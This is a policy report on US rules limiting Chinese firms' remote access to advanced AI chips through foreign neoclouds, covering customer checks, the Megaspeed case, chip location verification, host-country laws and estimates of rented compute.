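Banks's office has said that his own proposal would write into law, for 18 months, the existing ban on shipping the most advanced chips to China and certain other countries. That would make it harder for a president to approve such shipments, but it would not determine whether a Japanese company may rent its chips to Tencent.

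Passing the Remote Access Security Act would carry a small legal risk for BIS. Neoclouds facing penalties over earlier rentals would argue that BIS lacked the power to regulate them before the Act, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. BIS could reply that Congress often confirms existing powers to end a dispute, and the bill's sponsors could support that reply by stating in the text that the Act confirms an existing power. The Act would also do little about a foreign owner that wants no more American chips, because clearer legal authority would not give BIS any more control over a data center abroad.

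## How suppliers and neoclouds check who uses the chips

The remote access rule depends on what suppliers and neoclouds know about their customers, so they need a way to check who those customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another restricted country. Overseas data centres that serve companies from those countries also have to identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Lawyers and bankers call these know-your-customer checks.

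### What a neocloud can see

A neocloud knows who signed the contract, which bank account pays the bills and which internet addresses the customer connects from. It also knows exactly how many chips it has assigned to the customer and for how long, because it charges for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) categorizes the information that cloud companies hold, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies. The table adapts that list to neoclouds.

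| Information | Does the neocloud have it? | What it helps establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who signed and who pays | The signatory may not be the user |
| Chips and hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer can have done | Gives no sign of the kind of work |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the work looks like training | Patterns change with new models and chips |
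| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Sometimes | The same, more precisely | Harder to collect on bare-metal machines |
| Code, training data and finished model | No | What the customer is making | Clouds keep themselves from looking, by design |

A neocloud can use its billing records to estimate how many calculations a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time rented and the share of that speed a real job achieves. A B300, for example, can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a training job achieves 34 percent of that, 10,000 B300s reach 10^26 operations in about 76 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that number as the threshold for reporting training runs. The neocloud could therefore tell that a customer was able to do a training run of that size, but not that it had done one.

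Usage patterns can help a provider infer what a customer is running. Training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues describe software that learned from such readings to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy in a commercial data centre would probably be lower. Even a 5 percent error rate would mean 50 wrong labels in every 1,000 jobs, which is too many if each wrong label leads to a report to the government.

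Under the remote access rule, a neocloud needs to know what its customer is running only if the customer relies on the exemption for recommendation systems.

A neocloud knows least about who uses its chips when it sells through a reseller. Its records show one large account that pays on time, though the reseller may have divided the chips among twenty companies. The neocloud can still tell from machine readings how hard the chips are working, but not which companies are using them.

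### A check on a customer that wants 2,000 chips

Suppose a Singapore company asks a Japanese neocloud for 2,000 B300s in Osaka for two years. At the price in Datasection's Sydney contract, the customer would pay about $59 million a year, and the cluster would be nine times the rule's threshold.

The neocloud first confirms that the company signing the contract exists, that the person signing has authority to do so, and that the money comes from an account in the company's name. It should also ask whether a company of that size could plausibly need and afford the chips. A shell company can pass the formal checks because it is registered and has a bank account, but its need for the chips and ability to pay for them are usually less plausible. Datasection's intermediary, for example, has a few tens of thousands of dollars in capital, so it must be getting its $59 million from someone else.

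The customer's ultimate parent is harder to find. Greenberg Traurig recommends that sellers identify parent companies and their headquarters before shipment, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises doing so for end users as well as customers. The neocloud would ask for an ownership chart and check each level against company registers, annual accounts and commercial databases. Some countries don't publish who owns a company, and a registered shareholder may hold the shares for someone else. If the chain ends in a place where nobody can confirm the owner, the neocloud can rely only on what the customer says.

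US rules can also treat the same owners differently. The chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A separate September 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a company as blacklisted if blacklisted companies own at least half of it. According to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, BIS adds their stakes together, so two blacklisted shareholders with 30 and 25 percent would be enough. It also treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign requiring more checks. BIS suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A careful neocloud would collect the ownership percentages anyway, since it needs most of the same documents to find the parent.

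Next, the neocloud has to find out who will use the chips. An AI developer renting for itself can describe its models, introduce its engineers and explain why it needs 2,000 chips. A reseller may refuse to name its customers, perhaps only because it fears the neocloud will deal with them directly. The neocloud could promise not to approach them, or let an outside law firm check the names. If the reseller still refuses, the neocloud cannot tell whether it needs a licence, and for a cluster this large it should turn down the deal.

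The contract then records what the customer has said. The customer would typically commit to name all end users, ask before reselling, report any change of owner and let the neocloud suspend service if the law requires it. If the customer is a shell company with no assets, the neocloud would recover little by suing over a broken promise. A guarantee from the parent company is better, and the parent has to identify itself to give one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their contracts as well as their checks in light of the new rule.

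The last step is to repeat the check, because a customer's status can change. A customer with 200 B300s is under the threshold but would cross it by adding 23 more. Its status can also change without a new order, for example if a Chinese group buys a Japanese start-up that already rents 2,000 chips. Banks handle this with regular reviews and alerts for unusual events. A neocloud could do the same, with alerts for when a different company starts paying the bills or the customer asks for a second site.

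These checks don't rule out an honest mistake, but they make "we didn't know" more believable. They also cost little compared with a $59 million contract. The neocloud's self-interest is the larger obstacle, because a company that earns most of its revenue from one customer has a strong reason not to ask a question whose answer could end the contract.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

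Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud companies a formal part in regulating AI. Governments already rely on banks to check customers and report suspicious payments, and on airlines to verify passengers' identities, and airlines can refuse to let passengers board. The most capable AI models need so much computing that few companies can supply it and few customers buy it, so a government could watch a small number of large contracts without monitoring everyone else.

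Under the proposal, cloud companies would protect models and data from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers report about themselves and their work, and cut off customers that break the rules. For example, if a developer had to notify the government before a very large training run, its cloud company could ask for proof of the notice before releasing the chips, then compare actual usage with what the developer had declared. It would contact the government only if the two did not match.

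Controlling access through cloud companies is more precise and easier to reverse than banning chip exports. A cloud company can cut off one customer in an afternoon, while a country that has received 10,000 chips keeps them. Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible to keep records with existing tools, and feasible to check the identities of large customers. Verifying the code or training data was not yet possible without reading the customer's files. They hoped that secure areas built into newer chips would eventually let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else.

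Foreign developers have good reason to worry about such a system, because an American cloud company would be collecting information that the US government could demand. Some might move to a country with fewer rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest an international body, modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, with access to advanced chips limited to countries that join. That would be hard to negotiate, since many governments want more computing at home and some would see lax oversight as a way to attract it.

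The government would also have to oversee the cloud companies that do the checking. Heim and colleagues worry most about an AI developer that owns its cloud company or has close financial ties with it, because both gain if nobody reports a violation. They suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for the cloud companies themselves. Their concern applies equally to a neocloud with one anchor customer, even if neither owns a share of the other.

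### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers that trained very large models. It would have let the department restrict accounts with a record of malicious cyber activity, or all customers from a country with such a record.

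Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would send business to foreign competitors. Heim and colleagues favoured checking only the largest users of AI chips. This narrower check suits neoclouds better because they earn most of their money from a few large contracts. It would also exempt small customers, such as a student who rents one chip for an evening.

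The proposal would not have covered a case like Datasection's, because a Japanese company that rents out its own chips in Japan is neither a US provider nor a reseller of a US provider's services. The remote access rule, by contrast, applies to data centres abroad but apparently not to those in the United States.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department is not known to have finalized the rule it proposed in 2024. The proposal also relied on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably revive the identity checks without a new law. The duty to report large training runs came from Biden's order and would be harder to revive.

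Parts of the wider idea of using cloud companies as intermediaries have survived. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has applied know-your-customer requirements case by case, through individual licences and agreements with particular countries. The remote access rule goes further because it applies to data centres whose operators never applied for a licence. No general US law yet requires neoclouds to monitor what their customers train.

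### Limits set by Nvidia and its sellers

Nvidia set its own limit on Chinese business shortly before the rule appeared, but reports differ on whether the limit is based on revenue or GPUs. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a requirement that cloud companies earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia refused to sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

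The two versions can give opposite results. A neocloud might rent 6,000 old chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour each and 4,000 new ones to American customers at $5. The Chinese customers would have 60 percent of the chips but provide 37.5 percent of the revenue, so the neocloud would pass if Nvidia counted revenue but fail if it counted chips. Counting chips better measures how much computing Chinese companies get, though it treats an old chip as equal to a new one.

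Neither version matches the US rule well, because Nvidia looks at a share and BIS at an amount. A neocloud with 100,000 B300s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, even though that is about 220 times the BIS threshold. A newcomer with 300 B300s that rented 200 to a Chinese start-up would exceed Nvidia's limit but stay under the BIS threshold. Nvidia's limit makes more sense as a way to avoid neoclouds that exist mainly to serve China.

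After the rule took effect, some companies that sell Nvidia's chips went much further, telling neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if Chinese companies would get any of the resulting capacity, Stan reports, citing a CNBC story based on two unnamed people. It is unclear how many sellers have done this. A limit of zero is easy for a seller to defend because the seller doesn't have to add up chips across linked data centres or decide whether a customer's work counts as a recommendation system.

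That simplicity means turning away lawful business. A Chinese start-up that wants 50 chips needs no licence under the remote access rule, but a neocloud may have to refuse it to keep its supplier. A licence might not help a larger customer either, because BIS can't force a seller to make a sale it has permitted. Datasection could get permission to serve the customer reported to be Tencent and still be unable to obtain the remaining servers.

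The refusal also has the same weakness as any other check, which is that each company in the chain knows its own customer better than it knows the end user. The seller relies on what the neocloud tells it, and the neocloud may rely on what a reseller tells it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how hard it can be to establish where chips went, even after several inspections. Since 2023 it has reportedly bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

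US officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of those chips to China. Renting servers in a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese company was generally lawful at the time, but moving those servers to Shanghai without a US licence was not.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

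Megaspeed denies breaking any law. In a December 2025 statement, reproduced in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the claims of diversion were "debunked".

Testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes both statements look too strong. Huang told US senators in December 2026 that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found nothing to support the claims, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to open some of them. The visits are evidence about the machines Nvidia's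 staff saw, but they don't show what was in the other boxes or where the equipment went later.

Megaspeed also kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025. Bloomberg found that it had imported $787 million of them after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). That would be roughly 12,000 chips at the price Datasection paid for its servers, or 23,000 at Megaspeed's own average price. Nvidia may still have kept its word, since server makers and resellers may have supplied the chips or earlier orders may have arrived late.

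Other governments are looking into the same shipments. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through it to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, Tang reports, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that some of Megaspeed's chips had been found in Shanghai.

In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies it regards as affiliates on the Entity List, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). BIS usually refuses licences to supply listed companies. The listing is weaker evidence than a conviction, because the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US interests. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were known as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed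 Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and none were known by early December.

It is well established that Megaspeed bought a very large number of chips, that Nvidia cut it off and that the US government blacklisted it. The diversion remains an allegation. The reports from Shanghai and the unopened boxes make it more plausible, but no court has tested this evidence.

### Checking where a chip is

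A way to verify a chip's location remotely would have answered part of the Megaspeed question without a physical inspection. Tang reports that US senators have proposed asking the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that it would notice if they moved to a forbidden country. The proposal is not known to have become law.

One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted computer in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that no other machine can answer in its place. At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between the two. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there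 would take at least 38 milliseconds.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion can delay the reply from a nearby chip. A distant chip still can't appear near as long as its key is safe. The trusted computer would have to try several times, and might need help from trusted computers in other cities. A chip that is switched off or still in its box can't reply at all, but an inspector would at least know which chips to ask about. The test wouldn't require access to the customer's data.

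A chip's location does not show who is using it, however. A B300 in Osaka would send the same reply in the same time whether a Japanese bank or Tencent was using it, because both would use it remotely. Checking where the customer connects from may not help either, since a Chinese company can have engineers in Tokyo. A location test could catch the kind of diversion that officials suspect at Megaspeed, but for a cluster like Datasection's, BIS would still need the neocloud's customer records.

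## What host governments require

BIS has no police powers in Osaka or Johor, so it can inspect a neocloud's machines and customer records there only if the owner or the host government cooperates. Host governments have their own laws on exports, foreign ownership, land and power. In Japan, Australia, Malaysia and Singapore, these laws mostly deal with moving hardware out of the country or buying into a local company, and a customer who rents chips remotely does neither.

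| Country | Local limit on renting to a Chinese-headquartered company | Main enforcers of local law |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No specific rule known | Trade ministry, finance ministry |
| Australia | No general rule known, but ministers have some security powers | Defence, Treasury and Home Affairs |
| Malaysia | No general rule known, but official advice to follow the US rule and avoid seven named firms | Trade ministry and its investment agency |
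| Singapore | No general rule known, but lying about the end user can be a crime | Singapore Customs and the police |

### Japan

Japan controls exports and foreign investment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of listed goods, including some high-performance computers, and transfers of listed technology. It can also require a licence for unlisted goods that may end up in weapons. A neocloud that wanted to send its B300 servers from Osaka to Shanghai would have to check with METI first.

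Renting those servers to a company in Shanghai is different because no hardware leaves Japan. The neocloud could still need a licence if it gave the customer controlled software or technical data. Under METI's guidance on cloud services, the test is whether a contract's purpose is to provide controlled technology, and storage that customers use for their own files is generally excluded. This reasoning is close to that of BIS's 2009 opinion and suggests that an ordinary rental to Tencent is lawful under Japanese export law.

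The investment rules would apply if Tencent wanted to buy a stake in the neocloud. A foreign investor generally has to notify the government before buying 1 percent or more of a listed company in a sensitive sector, such as data processing. The finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the sector can then block the purchase or ask for changes. A customer that only rents chips buys no shares, even if it provides nearly all of the company's revenue.

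Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has more influence over the companies it subsidises, because it can attach conditions to their grants, but it does not subsidise Datasection. Japan's energy-efficiency law also sets a benchmark of 1.4 for data centres' power usage effectiveness, but this does not restrict whose computing jobs they run, including Tencent's.

The Japanese government has made no known statement about the US rule or, despite press reports about Tencent, about Chinese companies using chips in Japan. On 16 November, the day BIS announced the rule, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that Japan was joining the United States, Britain and others to strengthen the security of AI supply chains. The article appeared before dawn in Washington, so it is evidence of general cooperation but not of Japan's view of the rule.

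### Australia

Australia's Department of Defence licenses exports of listed military and dual-use goods. Since 2024 the law has also covered giving controlled technology to many foreign nationals inside Australia. Giving controlled technical data to a Chinese engineer visiting a Sydney data centre could therefore require a permit, but letting a colleague in Shenzhen use the centre's chips remotely generally would not.

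A 1995 law on weapons of mass destruction goes further because it covers services as well as goods. A neocloud could break it just by renting out chips that it had good reason to suspect would help a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The law depends on what the customer is doing, so it would not stop Tencent from renting chips for its ordinary business.

Australia's Treasurer reviews foreign investment, and is stricter about companies that handle government data or other critical data. A lease likely to last more than five years can count as an interest in land, so a foreign neocloud like Datasection may need approval to lease its building, though a customer using its chips remotely would not.

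Australia has one power that could remove a Chinese tenant. If the domestic intelligence agency makes an adverse assessment, the Home Affairs minister can use the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to direct the operator of a critical asset to stop an activity that threatens security. The Act covers data centres that store or process data for governments or for other critical businesses. A data hall that contains only one foreign customer's rented chips may well fall outside the Act.

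New rules on power could cost neoclouds more than any of these laws. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed a national framework for large data centres, with requirements on electricity, grid connections and water, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). Operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use. A 100-megawatt site running constantly would need about 400 megawatts of solar panels if the panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output. The government still has to consult on the details, including which sites count as large.

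Australia's government, like Japan's, has made no known statement on Chinese use of chips in its territory or on the remote access rule. The governing Labor Party did react to a separate White House push on "AI sovereignty", according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026).

### Malaysia

Malaysia has gone furthest of the four in controlling American chips specifically. Since July 2025, exporting high-performance US-origin AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act. The trade ministry introduced the requirement after pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

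A company needs the permit to move a server across Malaysia's border, whether it is sending the server from Johor to Shanghai or shipping it from Taiwan to Shanghai through a Malaysian port. It does not need one to rent a server that stays in Johor to a customer in Shanghai.

The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, came close to saying so himself on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked him about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Johari replied "I cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate the company if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. His ministry runs the permit system, so the remark is good evidence of how Malaysia interprets its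 own law, though it is not a legal opinion.

He changed his position soon after BIS announced its rule. On 18 November he said that data centre operators should comply, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once the United States had explained the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By then Malaysia was also investigating Megaspeed's local unit. A week later the Financial Times reported that Malaysia had told the 117 projects to comply, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

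The instruction does not appear to make breaching the US rule a crime in Malaysia, but the government can put pressure on operators in other ways. Its investment agency, MIDA, handles project approvals and tax incentives, cloud providers need a licence from the communications regulator, and the state of Johor vets applications for new sites. An operator that is still expanding therefore has good reason to treat official advice as binding.

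On 24 November the trade ministry gave more specific advice, asking MIDA to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and six of its affiliates, all of which the United States had just blacklisted. The US list puts three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but the ministry counts only two and says the third does not operate there. Tan describes the third as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The advice does not name Tencent or Alibaba, so an operator serving either has to check the US rule to find out whether it can continue.

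Johari is considering a law to monitor the operations of Malaysia's data centres, and wants applicants to disclose each facility's operator, location and number of GPUs. Those details would help Malaysia notice if chips went missing, but they would not reveal a Chinese tenant unless the law also required operators to name their customers.

### Singapore

Singapore also controls exports under its own law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which Singapore Customs enforces. The day after BIS announced the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). It can do both because companies often break Singaporean law, usually by lying, when they evade US controls.

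Singapore has already used its fraud law in this way. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The same month, police and customs began investigating Megaspeed, also over possible false declarations about servers. That investigation ended with a stern warning to a former executive for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. A neocloud that openly rented chips to a Chinese company, and told its supplier so, would have committed neither offence.

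Singapore's other laws give it some choice over who builds and owns data centres. The government rations new capacity, so it can pick operators it trusts. It can also vet purchases of large stakes in companies it has designated as critical under the Significant Investments Review Act. The government is not known to have used either power to set conditions about Chinese customers.

Tham reports that customers in Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from chip sales on 2025 figures, but that only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most are shipped directly elsewhere. This trade worries Washington, but Singapore Customs can't inspect goods that never arrive, so it has to rely on the paperwork of the companies that ordered them.

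Wong said he was more concerned about chips that Singaporean companies actually use. His government has therefore offered to help US officials carry out checks, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025, and is asking for easier access for companies that Washington trusts. Two Singaporean ministries were already discussing this with US authorities on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said it could shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Singaporean companies had not received an exemption by then.

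### A lawful contract that needs a US licence

Suppose a Malaysian operator signed a three-year contract in late 2025 to rent 2,000 B300s in Johor to a company headquartered in China. The contract is still lawful in Malaysia, but under the US rule the operator now needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service. If BIS refuses, the operator can keep serving the customer and risk US penalties, or stop and risk a lawsuit.

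Malaysia allows the rental but does not require it, so the operator can obey both countries' laws by ending the service. Doing so would break its promise to the customer, and the dispute will be over who pays for that.

A well-drafted contract includes a clause that lets the operator suspend service if export law forbids it. Without one, the operator may have a weak defence. Courts in Malaysia, Singapore and Australia draw on English contract law, under which a court generally won't enforce a promise to do something illegal in the place where it must be done. The servers run in Johor, where the service is legal, so a US ban may not excuse the operator. The operator could argue that the new rule made the contract impossible to perform as intended, but courts rarely accept that argument. Japanese courts would apply different doctrines, but the clause would be just as useful to a Japanese operator.

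The amount at stake depends on rental prices. Stan reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index kept by the trading firm Liquid Compute. If the Chinese customer had been paying $3.39, as in Datasection's Sydney contract, renting 2,000 replacement chips for the remaining two years would cost it an extra $133 million. It could claim that sum as damages, but it would struggle to prove the loss if no other large supplier could legally serve it either.

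The operator would meanwhile have 2,000 chips to rent out at the higher price, so it might gain about as much as it owed if it found a customer quickly. Liquid Compute's chief executive says Asia-Pacific neoclouds that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies have spare capacity and are trying to place it in the United States. The index fell by 7 percent in less than a month, and its prices may be for shorter rentals than the one the operator lost. An operator that signed its Chinese customer at October's prices would probably lose money on the replacement.

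Other commitments continue when the customer leaves. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026) that some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for future AI demand, half of it for Chinese clients, and would owe a penalty if they did not use it. He thought up to half of the future capacity signed in Southeast Asia might never appear. He is anonymous and gave no figures to support this estimate, so it is better treated as a sign of the industry's mood than as a forecast.

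Chinese law adds a risk for operators with business in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A neocloud with a subsidiary in Shanghai could lose assets there for obeying BIS export rules. A neocloud could mostly ignore a Chinese judgment if it had no business or assets in China, unless a court elsewhere enforced it.

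### Why future chips matter to host governments

The US rule can affect Malaysia's data centres without being part of Malaysian law. Of the 117 data centres Malaysia has approved, 55 were operating in November 2026, according to Tan. The other 62 still need equipment, and any that plan to use advanced AI chips will need US permission or an American owner. Mustaffa reports that the 117 projects could draw about 23,500 megawatts. If a tenth of that went to AI, it would power nearly 1.2 million current chips at the earlier example's 2 kilowatts each.

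Malaysia's government therefore has much more to lose than one operator's rent. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35 percent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. If it protected a neocloud that defied the rule, the United States could refuse licences for other data centres and cloud projects in the country, or impose the import restrictions that the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened.

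Lenders are likely to act on that risk before either government does. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that financing could become harder to get for projects that rely mainly on Chinese tenants or can't show how they would satisfy the US rule.

Japan and Australia could lose their easier access to chips, so they too have a reason to stop a local company from openly ignoring the rule. They might have to rely on informal pressure, since no local law is known to forbid the rental. Their silence so far could mean that they are applying such pressure, or that they see the rental as a private contract between companies.

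US influence is weaker where Chinese investment also matters. Mustaffa reports that American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of Malaysia's approved investment in those nine months and Chinese investors for about RM38 billion. Malaysia has so far asked its data centres to follow the US rule but has not told them to turn away all Chinese customers. An operator can comply by getting a licence or by keeping each linked group of sites under the threshold, and smaller Chinese tenants can stay.

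## Whether limiting rented compute works

Chinese companies rent foreign computing power equal to roughly a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the main estimates from 2026. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the true amount could be anywhere from just over half that to several times as much.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B300 counts as about 2.3. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that all the computing power available to Chinese companies came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

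| Source of computing power | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

ChinaTalk estimated the rented figure with a simulation. It listed the foreign clusters that Chinese companies reportedly use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for unreported clusters. It then drew values from those ranges many times. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk considers rentals from neoclouds the least understood part.

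A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. The agreement is some evidence for the total but little evidence for the rental estimate, since an overestimate of rented chips could cancel out an underestimate of smuggled ones.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) instead sets a lower and an upper limit on the amount. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and chips that American AI developers already use. That leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. She thinks the true amount is near the lower limit if the press reports are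 accurate.

In October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also estimated rentals at about a million at the end of 2026. Without new limits, it expected rentals to reach 2.8 million a year later, or about a third of China's computing power (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*).

These estimates are less independent than they look because King and ChinaTalk both rely on press reports, and one new report can change them considerably. In October, China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) described a Tencent lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If the chips are B300s, that lease alone equals more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's middle estimate. Datasection's planned 15,000 chips would equal about 3 percent of it.

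Electricity demand gives a rough check on these numbers. A million H100-equivalents would be about 440,000 B300s, which would need 880 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each, as in the earlier example. That is physically plausible, since customers in Johor alone have signed for more than 2,300 megawatts of data centre capacity. Nine million would need about 7,900 megawatts, and a rental business of that size would be hard to hide.

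### Kimi K3 and the BIS review

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that foreign Nvidia chips were decisive in developing the model.

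Both accounts make it likely that much of the computing for Kimi K3 ran on rented chips, though neither establishes what share. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot denied that this explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own changes to the model's design. If distillation helped, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what developers can achieve with rented chips alone.

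The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad, where they can use better chips, and serve them at home.

Smaller rentals matter too. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the same efficiency as DeepSeek's training run for V3, 2,300 B200s would need about 22 days to supply the computing that DeepSeek reported. Noah Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That understates what the cluster can do, although leading models have grown a great deal since 2024.

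Soon after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing Chinese access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 7 August. Officials were drawing up one list of countries whose black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual because most such remote use was legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved draft rules that would have limited sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

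BIS is not known to have made either list public. The review may have influenced the choice of countries for the November rule, but how much is hard to judge because officials outside BIS wrote that rule.

### The case for limits

A rented B300 does the same arithmetic as one the customer owns, so refusing to sell Tencent the chip achieves little if Tencent can rent it from a company nearby. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this argument in a letter urging the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act (ARI, 2026). The letter cites Tencent's reported use of Datasection and a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions, had accessed banned chips through cloud providers.

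The argument that renting chips can substitute for owning them is most convincing for training. A developer needs the chips for some weeks or months, and once it has downloaded the finished model, it keeps the model even if it loses access to the chips. Serving a model requires chips every day, so the developer depends on continued access. Renting is no substitute for some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, which need chips where they operate.

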